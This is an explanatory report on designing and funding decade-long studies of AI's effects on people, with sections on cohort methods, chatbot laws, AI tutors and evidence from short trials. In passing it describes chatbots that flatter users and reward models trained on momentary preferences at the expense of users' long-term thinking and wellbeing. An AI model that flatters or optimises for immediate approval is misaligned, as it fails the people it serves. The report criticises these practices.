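# Choosing and funding decade-long studies of how AI affects people

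## What decade-long studies of AI's effects on people are

A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly. A decade-long study of AI's effects on people also records how much contact they have with AI at school, at work or for company, and what kind of contact it is. Researchers can then compare the health, jobs and unaided abilities of people with different amounts of contact. Applying this method to AI is new, but medicine and social science have used studies of this length for generations. The oldest British one still running began with babies born in 1946.

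Decade-long studies are worth considering because some of AI's effects on people may be slow to appear. KIOS's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) describes a review of AI in education by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The reviewers held interviews and focus groups in 50 countries, read hundreds of research articles, and concluded that the risks to children currently outweigh the benefits, chiefly because pupils let AI do their thinking for them. They called their work a "premortem" because ChatGPT was barely three years old and long-term data did not exist. An experiment lasting one school term cannot show whether a child who lets a chatbot write her essays at nine will write as well as her peers at nineteen.

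Every longitudinal study starts with a baseline, the first measurement, against which researchers judge later change. Each round of measurement is called a wave. *The choice between a panel and cohort study design* (Lugtig and Smith, 2019) reports that British cohort studies have spaced their waves roughly two to six years apart, while most household panels interview every year and one Dutch internet panel does so every month. The gaps within a study are often uneven. Sometimes researchers schedule more waves between the ages of 18 and 30 because working lives change fastest then. Often the gaps depend on money, because funders tend to pay for one wave at a time and a team without funds postpones the next.

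Exposure is the amount and kind of contact with AI whose effects are under study, and it is harder to measure than exposure to cigarettes. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* reports that about two-thirds of American teenagers used AI chatbots in 2025 and about 30% used them daily, while 16% use them for casual conversation and 10% to 18% for emotional support or advice. Two teenagers may spend the same number of minutes with a chatbot, one checking his algebra and the other confiding in it. Because use is already this common, a study that recruits fifteen-year-olds today takes its first measurement after exposure has begun, so its baseline includes any effects AI has already had on them.

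Attrition is the loss of participants between waves. The 1946 British cohort began with 5,362 babies and had 2,149 members left in 2015, about 40%. Deaths accounted for part of the loss. A smaller sample makes estimates less precise, but attrition is a bigger problem when the people who leave differ from those who stay. In an invented example, a study follows 500 heavy users of AI and 500 light users, and AI has no effect on any of them. In both groups, half score 90 on a test and half score 110, for an average of 100. If half of the low scorers among the heavy users then stop answering, the remaining heavy users average a little over 103, and AI appears to raise test scores.

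### The main kinds of study, and what they can show about cause

*Analysing longitudinal data* (Kaye, Hardy and O'Neill, 2021) distinguishes three designs that funders can easily confuse. In a repeated cross-sectional study, researchers ask different people the same questions each time. A panel study follows the same individuals or households over time. A cohort study follows people who went through the same event, usually birth, at the same time. Only panel and cohort studies are longitudinal. A repeated cross-sectional study could show that fourteen-year-olds in 2036 read less well than those in 2026, but not which children fell behind or what they had been doing beforehand.

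A birth cohort is the natural choice for questions about development. Because everyone is the same age, researchers can design each wave around events such as starting secondary school at 12 or looking for work at 18. The study also records the order of events, so if heavy chatbot use at 10 precedes a fall in reading between 10 and 14, the fall cannot have caused the earlier use. This falls far short of proving that chatbot use caused the fall, because families whose children use AI early differ from other families in income, parental time and much else. Statisticians can directly adjust only for the differences that the study has measured. A birth cohort also leaves out people who migrate into the country later, so over the decades it becomes less representative of people that age in the country.

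Adult panels cover every age, and they suit questions about work. The British Household Panel Study began in 1991 with about 9,400 respondents, and its successor, Understanding Society, grew to about 50,000. According to Lugtig and Smith, the old panel contained about 60 women a year who gave birth, and the new one about 500. A general panel of modest size will likewise contain only a handful of translators or junior programmers. A panel helps show cause because it can compare the same person before and after her employer brings in AI. This comparison removes the influence of traits that stay fixed, like her schooling or temperament, but not of events that arrive together with the AI. For example, a firm that buys AI tools may be cutting staff in the same month.

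In a long randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to get the AI or not, then follow both groups. Because the groups differ at the start only by chance, any later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the AI. It is hard to keep the comparison group from using AI for ten years. Suppose steady use lowers a child's score on some test by ten points, and every child in the AI group uses it, but so do 60% of the comparison group. Average scores fall by ten points in the first group and six in the second, so the measured difference is only four points. The sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so this trial needs about six times as many children as one in which no one in the comparison group used the AI. The product being tested may also have disappeared long before the tenth year. A more workable trial randomises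 something brief, such as a year or two with an AI tutor, and follows the children for a decade afterwards. This gives a firm answer to a narrow question, but little evidence about changes that affect both groups at once, such as employers no longer hiring for a skill.

Studies that use linked administrative records need no interviews. The Northern Ireland Longitudinal Study, for example, links census returns, health registrations, and records of births, marriages and deaths for 28% of the population. Such datasets are large, and people don't drop out because they lose interest. But public registers don't include who uses chatbots, so researchers have to infer contact with AI from a person's occupation or from the date a school district adopted an AI system. Comparing early-adopting and late-adopting districts can come fairly close to an experiment if their outcomes followed the same trend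 before adoption, which researchers can check in the records.

### Age, generation and historical period

According to Bellwether, 9.4% of American children aged 8 to 9 and 20.5% of those aged 10 to 12 used generative AI apps on their devices in a 2026 study. Children may take up AI as they grow older, but a single survey cannot establish this, because the difference between the age groups could also come from the children being born in different years.

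Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues (2017) define age, period and cohort effects in *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach*. An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, such as the decline of the heart. A period effect comes with calendar time and can affect people of all ages, as a war does. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between generations, typically caused by something that happened early in life. For example, people who were in the womb during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 had worse health decades later.

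A small example with invented test scores shows how the three get tangled.

| Year of birth | Survey in 2026 | Survey in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60 (age 14) | 66 (age 18) |
| 2016 | 50 (age 10) | 56 (age 14) |
| 2020 | (age 6, not tested) | 46 (age 10) |

If we had only the 2026 column, we would see fourteen-year-olds score ten points higher than ten-year-olds. The gap could come from four years of growth, or it could equally be a lifelong advantage for children born in 2012, who learned to read before chatbots existed. We also couldn't see the effect of the period, because everyone took the test in the same year.

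In the second survey, the children born in 2016 have gained six points in four years, rather than the ten the first survey suggested, and ten-year-olds in 2030 score four points below ten-year-olds in 2026. *Changes in sobriety in the Swedish population over three decades* applies a useful rule to such data. If only one of the three effects is at work, two of the three comparisons (between ages in one survey, within a group over time, and between surveys at the same age) will agree and the third will show no difference. Here the comparisons give plus ten, plus six and minus four, so more than one effect is at work, which no single survey could have revealed.

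Yet two different explanations fit every number in the table. In the first, children gain 2.5 points for each year of age, and everyone, whatever their age, loses one point each calendar year. In the second, children gain 1.5 points for each year of age, the calendar year has no effect, and children born each year start one point lower than those born the year before and stay one point lower. The first explanation would justify worrying about adults as well as children, while the second would justify concentrating on early childhood.

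Further waves of data will not settle which story is right. Age equals the current year minus the year of birth, so if *A* is age, *P* the period and *C* the year of birth, then *A* − *P* + *C* is always zero. Adding any multiple of that expression to the formula for the score leaves every prediction unchanged, and subtracting it once turns the first story into the second. Gunzler, Perzynski and colleagues (2019) write in *Risk-period-cohort approach for averting identification problems in longitudinal models* that researchers can estimate only two of the three effects at a time. "Accelerated" designs, which follow several cohorts whose ages overlap, let researchers estimate cohort effects only with an added assumption, for example that there is no steady period trend. Lugtig and Smith hold that such designs do let researchers estimate cohort effects, but the table above already has that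 overlap, with two sets of fourteen-year-olds, and both stories still fit it.

Cohort effects are hard to identify when they follow a steady trend. *Testing Persistence of Cohort Effects in the Epidemiology of Suicide* points out that data can reveal a cohort effect that departs from a straight line. If children born after 2018 fell sharply below the trend and no older group did in any year, the generational explanation would fit best.

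Researchers can also measure AI use directly instead of relying on the calendar year as a proxy. Bijlsma and colleagues examine a two-step method. Applied to AI, the first step estimates how fast use rises with each calendar year, say by half an hour a week. The second estimates how scores vary with use among people of the same age and birth year, say two points lower for each weekly hour. Multiplying the two gives a loss of one point a year, the same as in the first story. The method works only if the data cover every route by which the period affects scores and nothing unmeasured drives both AI use and scores. Bijlsma and colleagues think such complete data unlikely in practice, and the estimates are biased without them. Good exposure data are still worth paying for, because they allow comparisons between people of the same age, in the same year, who differ in their contact with AI. Those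 comparisons get weaker as the last non-users disappear.

### The AI Century Study

The largest plan of this kind in the United States is the AI Century Study, which the non-profit American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2026) announced on 11 March. It is meant to run for 100 years, starting with the first children to grow up with AI in everyday life, and to cover learning, health, work and civic engagement. Children recruited now are unlikely to live to see it end, and AIR says it will follow families "for generations".

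The study follows a cohort, combining surveys and interviews with education, employment and health records where appropriate. AIR's *The AI Century Study* states that the study is non-experimental and will observe patterns and associations without altering anyone's exposure to AI. It therefore has all the limits of other birth cohorts in establishing cause. Its central question, how the age of AI changes the human condition, poses a further difficulty because children who have all grown up with AI include no comparison group from before it. The study will have to find one among older relatives or in other cohort studies that took similar measurements earlier.

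AIR describes the project as its own investment and expects partners from philanthropy, government, universities and possibly the private sector to support later phases. In October 2026 it brought in a new leader, Gaya Dowling. AIR's *Neuroscientist Gaya Dowling Joins the American Institutes for Research* reports that she had directed the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study since it began in 2015. That study, a $500 million project of the US National Institutes of Health, follows nearly 12,000 young people. AIR also launched Project Talent, a 1960 study of high school students whose data researchers still use to study dementia.

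AIR has published no sample size, budget or start date for data collection. None appears in the launch release, the study's own page, the announcement of Dowling's appointment or AIR's *AI Nexus* page. AIR's 2026 job advertisement, *Project Director, AI Century Study*, lists leading the study's design and seeking co-funding among the director's duties, which suggests that much was still undecided. Without the sample size and start date, outsiders cannot tell how small an effect the study could detect or when its tenth year will fall.

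Stanford University's AI100 also has a hundred-year horizon, but it follows no participants. Stanford HAI's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* traces the project to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, whose proposal Stanford accepted in 2014. Every five years a standing committee recruits a panel of experts to answer the same set of questions. The third panel, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its 127-page report on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Stanford calls AI100 "longitudinal", which is accurate in that the questions repeat, but its evidence about people comes from other researchers' work. A panel in 2036 will be able to report how AI affected children's development only if other researchers have tracked children in the meantime.

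### What a funder has to settle

The usual reason for paying for such measurements is to improve AI strategy, meaning the choices that governments, companies and funders make about how to build, release and govern AI. Examples include a legislature setting a minimum age for chatbot companions and a company deciding to sell a tutoring product to primary schools.

Those choices may have to be made in less than ten years. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and forecasters often use the full automation of work as a stand-in because it is easier to define. If transformative AI arrives halfway through a study, the skills under observation may no longer decide who earns a living, and the choices the study was meant to inform may already have been made. Nobody can confidently predict when it will arrive. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream*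 (2026) notes that the latest AI100 panel reviewed its predecessor's 2021 predictions and asked why the field's insiders had underestimated how far the technology would go.

Anyone considering whether to fund a decade-long study has to ask which study to choose, who should pay for it, and whether the results will arrive in time.

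## Listing the decisions that the results could change

A study has value for a decision only if at least one possible result would lead someone to act differently. If a minister has promised every school an AI tutor and will keep the promise whatever a study finds, the study has no value for that decision, even if it is excellent science. The result that would change the decision need not be likely. If the minister would instead withdraw the tutors on learning that pupils had become much worse at doing arithmetic unaided, the study would have some value to her even if she thought that result improbable.

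Calls for long studies often don't list the decisions that the results could change. Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (2026), for example, asks funders to support longitudinal research and policymakers to base policy on it, but doesn't name a policy that would change. A funder with two such proposals and money for one has little basis for choosing between them.

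### The decision record

Before the study starts, a funder can write a short decision record. It states who will decide and by when, what the options are, what the decider would choose today, what result would change that choice, and whether anyone could reverse the decision later.

New York's latest chatbot law is a good worked example. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and from 1 January 2027 it prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" in conversations with under-18s, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The banned features include flattery, claims to have human emotions, and any use of personal information the child shared more than 12 hours earlier, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). The law covers general chatbots as well as those sold as companions.

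For example, the New York legislature could keep, lengthen or drop the 12-hour limit on chatbots' memory of teenagers, and its next chance is any session in which it amends the law. Today it would keep the limit. It might drop it if teenagers in other states, whose chatbots remember them for months, turned out no lonelier at 20 than similar New Yorkers. The legislature can reverse the rule with an amendment, but it cannot undo the rule's effects on people who have already grown up under it. Whether the decision is reversible therefore needs separate answers for the rule and for those people.

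The result that would change the choice is the hardest entry to write honestly. "Evidence of harm" is too vague because it doesn't specify how much harm, to whom, or compared with what. A funder who writes down a specific result can check whether the study is large enough to detect it and ask the decision-maker whether it would change the choice.

### Five decisions

| Decision | Who decides, and by when | Options | Choice today | Result that would change it | Can it be reversed? |
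|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on AI companions for minors | State legislatures, from their 2027 sessions onwards; Congress | Require disclosures and crisis protocols; ban certain features; ban minors from companions | Mostly disclosures, crisis protocols and some limits on content; a broad feature ban in New York | Teenagers whose chatbots lack the banned features fare no better at 20 than similar teenagers whose chatbots have them | The law, yes; effects on those who have grown up, perhaps not |
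| AI tutors in schools | UK ministers, by the end of 2027; US school districts, at each purchase | Offer widely; offer only above a certain age, or only tools that give hints; do not offer | Offer tools nationally once they pass tests in schools | Pupils who had AI tutors at 14 do worse unaided at 18 than similar pupils who did not | Contracts, yes; missed practice, partly |
| Relying on human experts to check AI | AI companies, hospitals, other employers and regulators, before experts who trained without AI retire | Rely on human checks; require regular unaided practice; add safeguards that need no expert | Rely on human checks, mostly without required practice | After five years with AI, experts catch fewer planted errors than similar experts who kept practising unaided | Partly, while people who can teach the skills remain |
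| Support for workers entering AI-exposed jobs | Governments, in yearly budgets; employers, when they plan hiring | General help for job seekers; subsidised training posts; income support | General help | Starters in exposed jobs earn less ten years on than similar people, and training posts narrow the gap | Programmes, yes; a poor start to a career, partly |
| Speed of deploying systems people may depend on | AI companies, at each release; regulators, where they have the power | Release to everyone; release in stages; hold back features that foster dependence | Release widely once the system passes the company's own tests | Long-term users who lose the system cannot manage essential tasks again within weeks | Less easily each year, as more people depend on it |

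Governments have announced the dates in the first two rows. The timings and present choices in the other three are rough estimates, because thousands of employers and a handful of AI companies make those decisions piecemeal. This also makes the decisions harder to inform. For example, a hospital may act on the results of a study of expert skills while a software firm ignores them.

The entry on workers has two parts because finding a problem and choosing a remedy can require different studies. Suppose a panel study finds that junior programmers who started in 2026 earn 10% less in 2036 than similar people in other jobs. A government would know that it had a problem, but not whether to pay for training posts or income support. To choose, it would need a study that compares the two, which is impossible in a cohort where nobody received a training post. Similarly, a legislature could not work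 out which features of AI companions or tutors to ban from a finding about chatbots in general.

### Decisions already under way

State legislators are passing chatbot laws without waiting for long studies. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts about 100 chatbot bills and 16 laws in American states in 2026. The 16 probably include some older laws. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) also listed 16 enacted laws in August, but five of them appear among the 2025 laws in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), which leaves 11 new ones at that point.

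By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) had grown to nearly 126 bills in 37 states. New York's law came after the August list, and in September California's governor signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) examines a dozen state laws on companion chatbots. Three were in force by September, and nine take effect in 2027.

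JCOTS acknowledged that the science was unsettled but still concluded that the harms already visible warranted legislation. It also recommended reviewing the data from any new Virginia law after one year. One year is far too short to see a change in how children develop, but a legislature that reviews its law regularly can use a long study's results when they become available.

The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the health secretary to run a four-year longitudinal study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. According to JCOTS, the bill would also block states from passing laws on the matters it covers, so states could not use the study's results to write such laws. If the study found serious harm, only Congress could tighten those rules, and it has yet to pass a chatbot law.

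Schools have moved just as early. In *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, the UK government promises the tools to schools by the end of 2027. Its *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* sets out the plan to test the tools in schools first and offer the successful ones nationally. Schools Week's *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* reports that the 450,000 figure counts only pupils in years 9 to 11, who are roughly 13 to 16. A study of seven-year-olds would therefore be a poor guide to this programme.

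After the announcement, in June 2026, the government's preferred education research body opened a £2.5 million fund to fill what it called an "urgent evidence gap" about AI and learning (Kenney, 2026, *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*). In the United States, an executive order of April 2025 promoted AI in classrooms from the earliest stages of education. Lee (2026), in the opinion piece *Beta Testing Childhood*, objects that neither government commissioned an assessment of how AI affects the developing brain. Lee would keep generative AI away from pupils aged 7 to 9 and allow supervised use from 10 to 12. Even if those age limits are wrong, they are useful to a funder, because a study can test whether AI tutoring affects children differently above and below them.

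A ten-year study can inform revisions of these laws and programmes but not their first versions, so its record should name the later amendment or the next round of purchasing that its results could change.

### Which decisions bear on transformative AI

If AI systems come to do most research and engineering, people will need ways to tell when those systems are wrong. Today people often rely on human experts for this. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) points out that heavy use of AI may erode the expertise people need to supervise it. The paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose expertise declined after early gains in productivity. Experts could therefore lose the ability to spot errors just as AI takes over consequential work.

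Evidence on how quickly people and institutions come to depend on AI would help companies and regulators decide how fast and how widely to release a system before they understand it well. A company that finds a dangerous fault in a system can withdraw it fairly easily if people use it for convenience, but will hesitate if hospitals cannot run without it or if millions of people would lose what they regard as a close friend.

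Decisions about AI companions and tutors are ordinary technology policy, much like rules on toys or television. Growing up reliant on chatbots could arguably make people worse at governing powerful AI, but today's pupils will hold few senior positions before the 2040s, so this would matter only if transformative AI arrives late. Support for workers is mostly ordinary policy too. However, today's junior staff would normally become the experts who check AI's work, so a study of young radiologists or programmers could inform both ordinary policy and the oversight of powerful AI.

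Some AI strategy budgets exist mainly because of concern about transformative AI, but funders could still reasonably use them to study AI companions or tutors. Legislatures are making decisions about these products now and could use the results. States may later extend the audits and reporting duties they create for chatbots to more capable systems, where evidence about whether those rules work would still be useful. Researchers can also use one cohort to answer several questions, and once they have recruited 10,000 people, an extra test costs little. If transformative AI is decades away, the effects of ordinary products like these may also be the largest that AI has on people for a long time.

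But education ministries and health agencies already have the duty and the money to study children. Funding for the $500 million ABCD Study, for example, came from a health budget. A grant from an AI strategy fund might only replace money they would have spent. Research on whether experts can still check AI has no such obvious sponsor.

An AI strategy budget has less reason to fund a study that would inform only the rules on AI companions or tutors. It would do better to pay for an add-on module, meaning new questions or tests in an existing longitudinal study. For example, a ministry could fund a panel of young workers, and the AI funder could add a yearly test of how many errors they catch in an AI system's work. The AI funder has more reason to pay for the panel itself if the ministry refuses and the panel would not otherwise exist.

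### Studies without a named decision

Long studies also support public accountability. JCOTS argues that governments were slow to regulate social media partly because companies kept the relevant data to themselves. Much of what the public learned came from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. An independent cohort would give people facts that no company controls. Accountability still depends on decisions, such as a parent cancelling a subscription or a regulator opening an investigation, so a funder can require named decisions here too. The records for these will have many decision-makers and only approximate dates.

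A better objection is that a study may have uses that nobody foresees. Project Talent, the 1960 study of high school students, was later used for dementia research, which its founders probably would not have listed in a decision record. Such uses can be very valuable, but any long, well-kept study may have them, so they seldom help a funder choose between two proposals. They are a good reason to measure broadly and to share the data.

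Court cases do have deciders and dates, but the record on social media suggests that they often don't need long studies. JCOTS describes a $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico for misleading the public about safety, and a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design. Both came while the independent science on mental health remained unsettled. ABC News reports that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026. Such claims depend heavily on what a company built and what it told its customers, which internal documents can prove years before a cohort grows up. A longitudinal study could show that a product raises the average risk of harm, which would matter in a claim over losses across a whole school district, but not that the product had harmed a particular child.

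Some researchers want to use long-term human outcomes to train AI models. Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the chatbot towards responses that this "reward model" scores highly. Denton and colleagues at Google call the result "alignment myopia" because the ratings capture what a user likes at the moment, but not how years of such responses affect her thinking, relationships, emotional resilience and sense of agency. They propose training that balances immediate usefulness against effects over months and years.

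Suppose a company trains its model to prefer responses with higher scores, where a response's score is its immediate rating plus *w* times its predicted effect on the user's later unaided ability. The company chooses *w*, the weight it gives to the future. When a pupil asks for help with an essay, a finished essay earns a rating of 9 and has a later effect of −4, while a set of hints earns 6 and has a later effect of +3. The essay scores 9 − 4*w* and the hints score 6 + 3*w*, so training favours hints once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. A long study could estimate the two later effects but not the right value of *w*, which depends on how far a company may override what people ask for. Denton and colleagues recognise this danger of paternalism, and want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values.

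They also identify practical obstacles. Diary studies and panels cover few people, so they produce little data compared with what training uses. Many things besides chatbots affect users' lives, so researchers struggle to trace a later outcome to one behaviour of one model. The evidence usually arrives after developers have finished the model it describes. Weak evidence about cause would be especially harmful here. For example, if pupils who asked for hints did well because they were keener to begin with, a chatbot that pressed hints on everyone might help nobody.

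Measuring over a longer period does not help if developers measure the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues recall that platforms with recommendation feeds moved from counting clicks to measuring "long-term value", which in practice mostly meant whether users kept coming back, a measure on which addictive products do well.

Training goals fit a decision record quite well. Before each major training run, an AI company decides how much weight to give later outcomes, and Denton and colleagues' account suggests that the weight is now close to zero. The company would have reason to raise it if a study identified a specific behaviour, such as giving hints before answers, that causes a lasting difference and that developers can still recognise in newer models. A trial could show this by randomly varying the behaviour and following users for years. A birth cohort study probably could not, because its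 members would use many different chatbots in ways that no researcher had assigned.

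## Taking stock of what shorter studies have found

Most studies of how AI affects people have lasted between a few weeks and a year. A funder should know what they found before paying for ten years of research, because a one-month trial can answer some questions that seem to need a decade. For other questions, a trial that short would find nothing even if the effect eventually became large.

### Relationships and mood

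*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a ChatGPT voice that was neutral or one that was more expressive, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

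The March 2025 version of the paper reported that people who used a voice chatbot ended slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. This estimate adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which may have biased it because the voices themselves led people to use it for longer. A later version reported no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, but the team did not assign how much people used it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. The trial's main weakness is that everyone in it had a chatbot, so it could compare kinds of chatbot but could not show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

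Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to that question by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 such services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, although 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The 14-day group's general mood and working hours did not change significantly.

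Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues say the effect persisted after people went back to AI, but the 14-day group also reported using AI less than before, which may explain part of the gap. That group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives at the follow-up, though they had not at the end of the 14 days.

The trial's main weakness is uneven attrition. Before the final survey, 14% of the 14-day group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group. A reanalysis that gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to leave produced similar estimates, but it could only adjust for differences the researchers had measured. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those asked to give up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better for it, and they could earn an $80 bonus for staying off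 AI.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found mixed evidence on whether chatbots make people lonelier. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported feeling more isolated on a single question about emotional isolation. The delay was four months, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Greater chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection.

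The two measures may disagree because a sense of isolation can change from month to month, while feelings of connection to others change slowly. If so, both results could be right, and a year was too short to detect a change in connection. The result on isolation may also be a fluke, since Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. The main weakness of these analyses is that nobody assigned the chatbot use, so something else, such as a divorce, could have increased both the use and the isolation. A funder could reasonably insist that a longer study include both measures.

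The opposite effect was more consistent, with people who felt worse on either measure going on to use chatbots more. Comparing users with non-users at one moment will therefore make chatbots look more harmful than they are. This is a problem for research on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) found lower well-being among users with few offline ties who sought emotional support from chatbots, but their well-being may well have been lower before they started using the app.

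Researchers at Aalto University in Finland and elsewhere tried to deal with this problem by using old social media posts. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), they examined what people wrote on Reddit before and after taking up companion chatbots such as Replika, and compared the change with that in similar people who had not. The users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts afterwards. They also expressed more emotion and more grief, which could be a healthy sign. In interviews, some users described the chatbot as a comfort and a place to rehearse difficult conversations. The main weakness is that the researchers inferred people's state of mind from their posts. Someone who has joined a forum where people talk openly about loneliness may write about it more without being any lonelier. Comparing users with similar people also cannot rule out that something else,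 such as a bereavement, led to both the Replika account and the sad posts.

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published *Wellbeing and AI use*, a larger survey of its own users, on 2 December 2026. The company notes that similar research on smartphones and social media often came well after people had adopted them, and calls its study an early attempt to do better. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. Anews reports that the time people spent with Claude was almost unrelated to their well-being. Those who said they used AI deliberately tended to report higher well-being than those who felt resigned to it.

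Life satisfaction, relationships and self-knowledge did not change significantly over the six months. Users' average rating of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and among those aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27. According to Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026), the biggest drop was on a statement about gaining new skills and knowledge, so Anthropic interprets the result as a feeling of slower progress rather than a loss of ability. Claude also interviewed 535 users about their skills, and 80% named a skill that had improved and 15% one that had got worse. The share who named a skill that had got worse was 25% among those aged 18 to 24 and 7% among those aged 45 and over.

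The study's biggest weakness is that it had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude. Many young people start a course or a first job in September, and plenty of them would feel less capable that month even without AI. Changes in Claude use did not explain the fall in confidence, and people who used Claude more felt, if anything, slightly more capable. Diario TI lists further limits: the participants were paid volunteers, Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and only 28% answered the second survey. People who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. The true fall in confidence was larger than measured if they cut down because they felt their skills slipping, but smaller if cutting down restored their confidence. Anthropic also sells Claude, the product it was studying. It plans another study of young people, including some who don't use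 Claude, which would supply the missing comparison.

The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier is suggestive but weak. The best evidence is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, which found a small effect over two weeks in people who mostly used AI for work and errands. None of these studies followed children.

### Learning and skill

The evidence on learning is stronger, because researchers can set a test without AI and mark it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer, and some with only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

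During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books. Students who had used the guarded tutor did about as well as those with only books, so the guardrails prevented the harm, but the gains in practice did not lead to better exam results.

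This is good causal evidence from a single autumn term. Its main weakness as a guide to policy is that the exam came straight after the practice. The students who scored 17% lower had missed part of a lesson, and the trial could not show whether they caught up by the summer or fell further behind as later lessons built on that one. The trial also took place in one school, with a chatbot now several generations old.

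In a smaller randomised trial, Anthropic found a similar loss among adults. It asked 52 mostly junior software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz shortly afterwards, the developers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the task slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Here too the main weakness is the short gap between learning and testing, though the sample was also small. A developer who scores badly in the first hour may know the library well after a month of using it.

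Both trials studied people who were learning something new. For skills that people already have, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish clinics introduced AI to highlight suspicious tissue on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

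A fall of six percentage points is large. It means that the doctors no longer found adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would have found them before. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison clinics that went without AI over the same months, so the rate may have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier. If AI was the cause, the 19 doctors lost a noticeable part of their skill within months, even though each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. That would make this one of the quickest effects to check. A hospital group could repeat the study in a year by introducing AI at randomly chosen clinics first.

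### Work

Two large studies in 2026 looked at whether AI is reducing employment among young people. In *No Widespread Displacement*, published in August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France, the French central bank, reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. But it found no discernible fall in the total number of people working in the exposed occupations.

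The American and French findings could describe the same process, in which employers hire fewer beginners and keep the staff they have. They look further apart than they are because one counts young workers and the other counts new permanent contracts and total staff. Suppose an occupation employs 10,000 people and hires 500 new graduates a year, each of whom stays in the 22-to-25 age group for four years, so that it has 2,000 workers of that age at any time. If employers hire 20% fewer graduates and change nothing else, the occupation has 100 fewer workers after a year, which is only 1% of its total and easy to miss. After four years the young group has shrunk by 20%, while total employment has fallen by 4%. French employers have a particular reason to adjust in this way, since dismissing permanent staff is expensive.

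The main weakness of both studies is that they sort people by how exposed their occupation is to AI, not by whether their employer uses it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Many of the jobs this affected, such as programming, are also among the most exposed to AI. Researchers can partly separate these effects from those of AI by comparing firms in the same industry that adopted AI at different times. This requires better data on adoption, but not a longer study.

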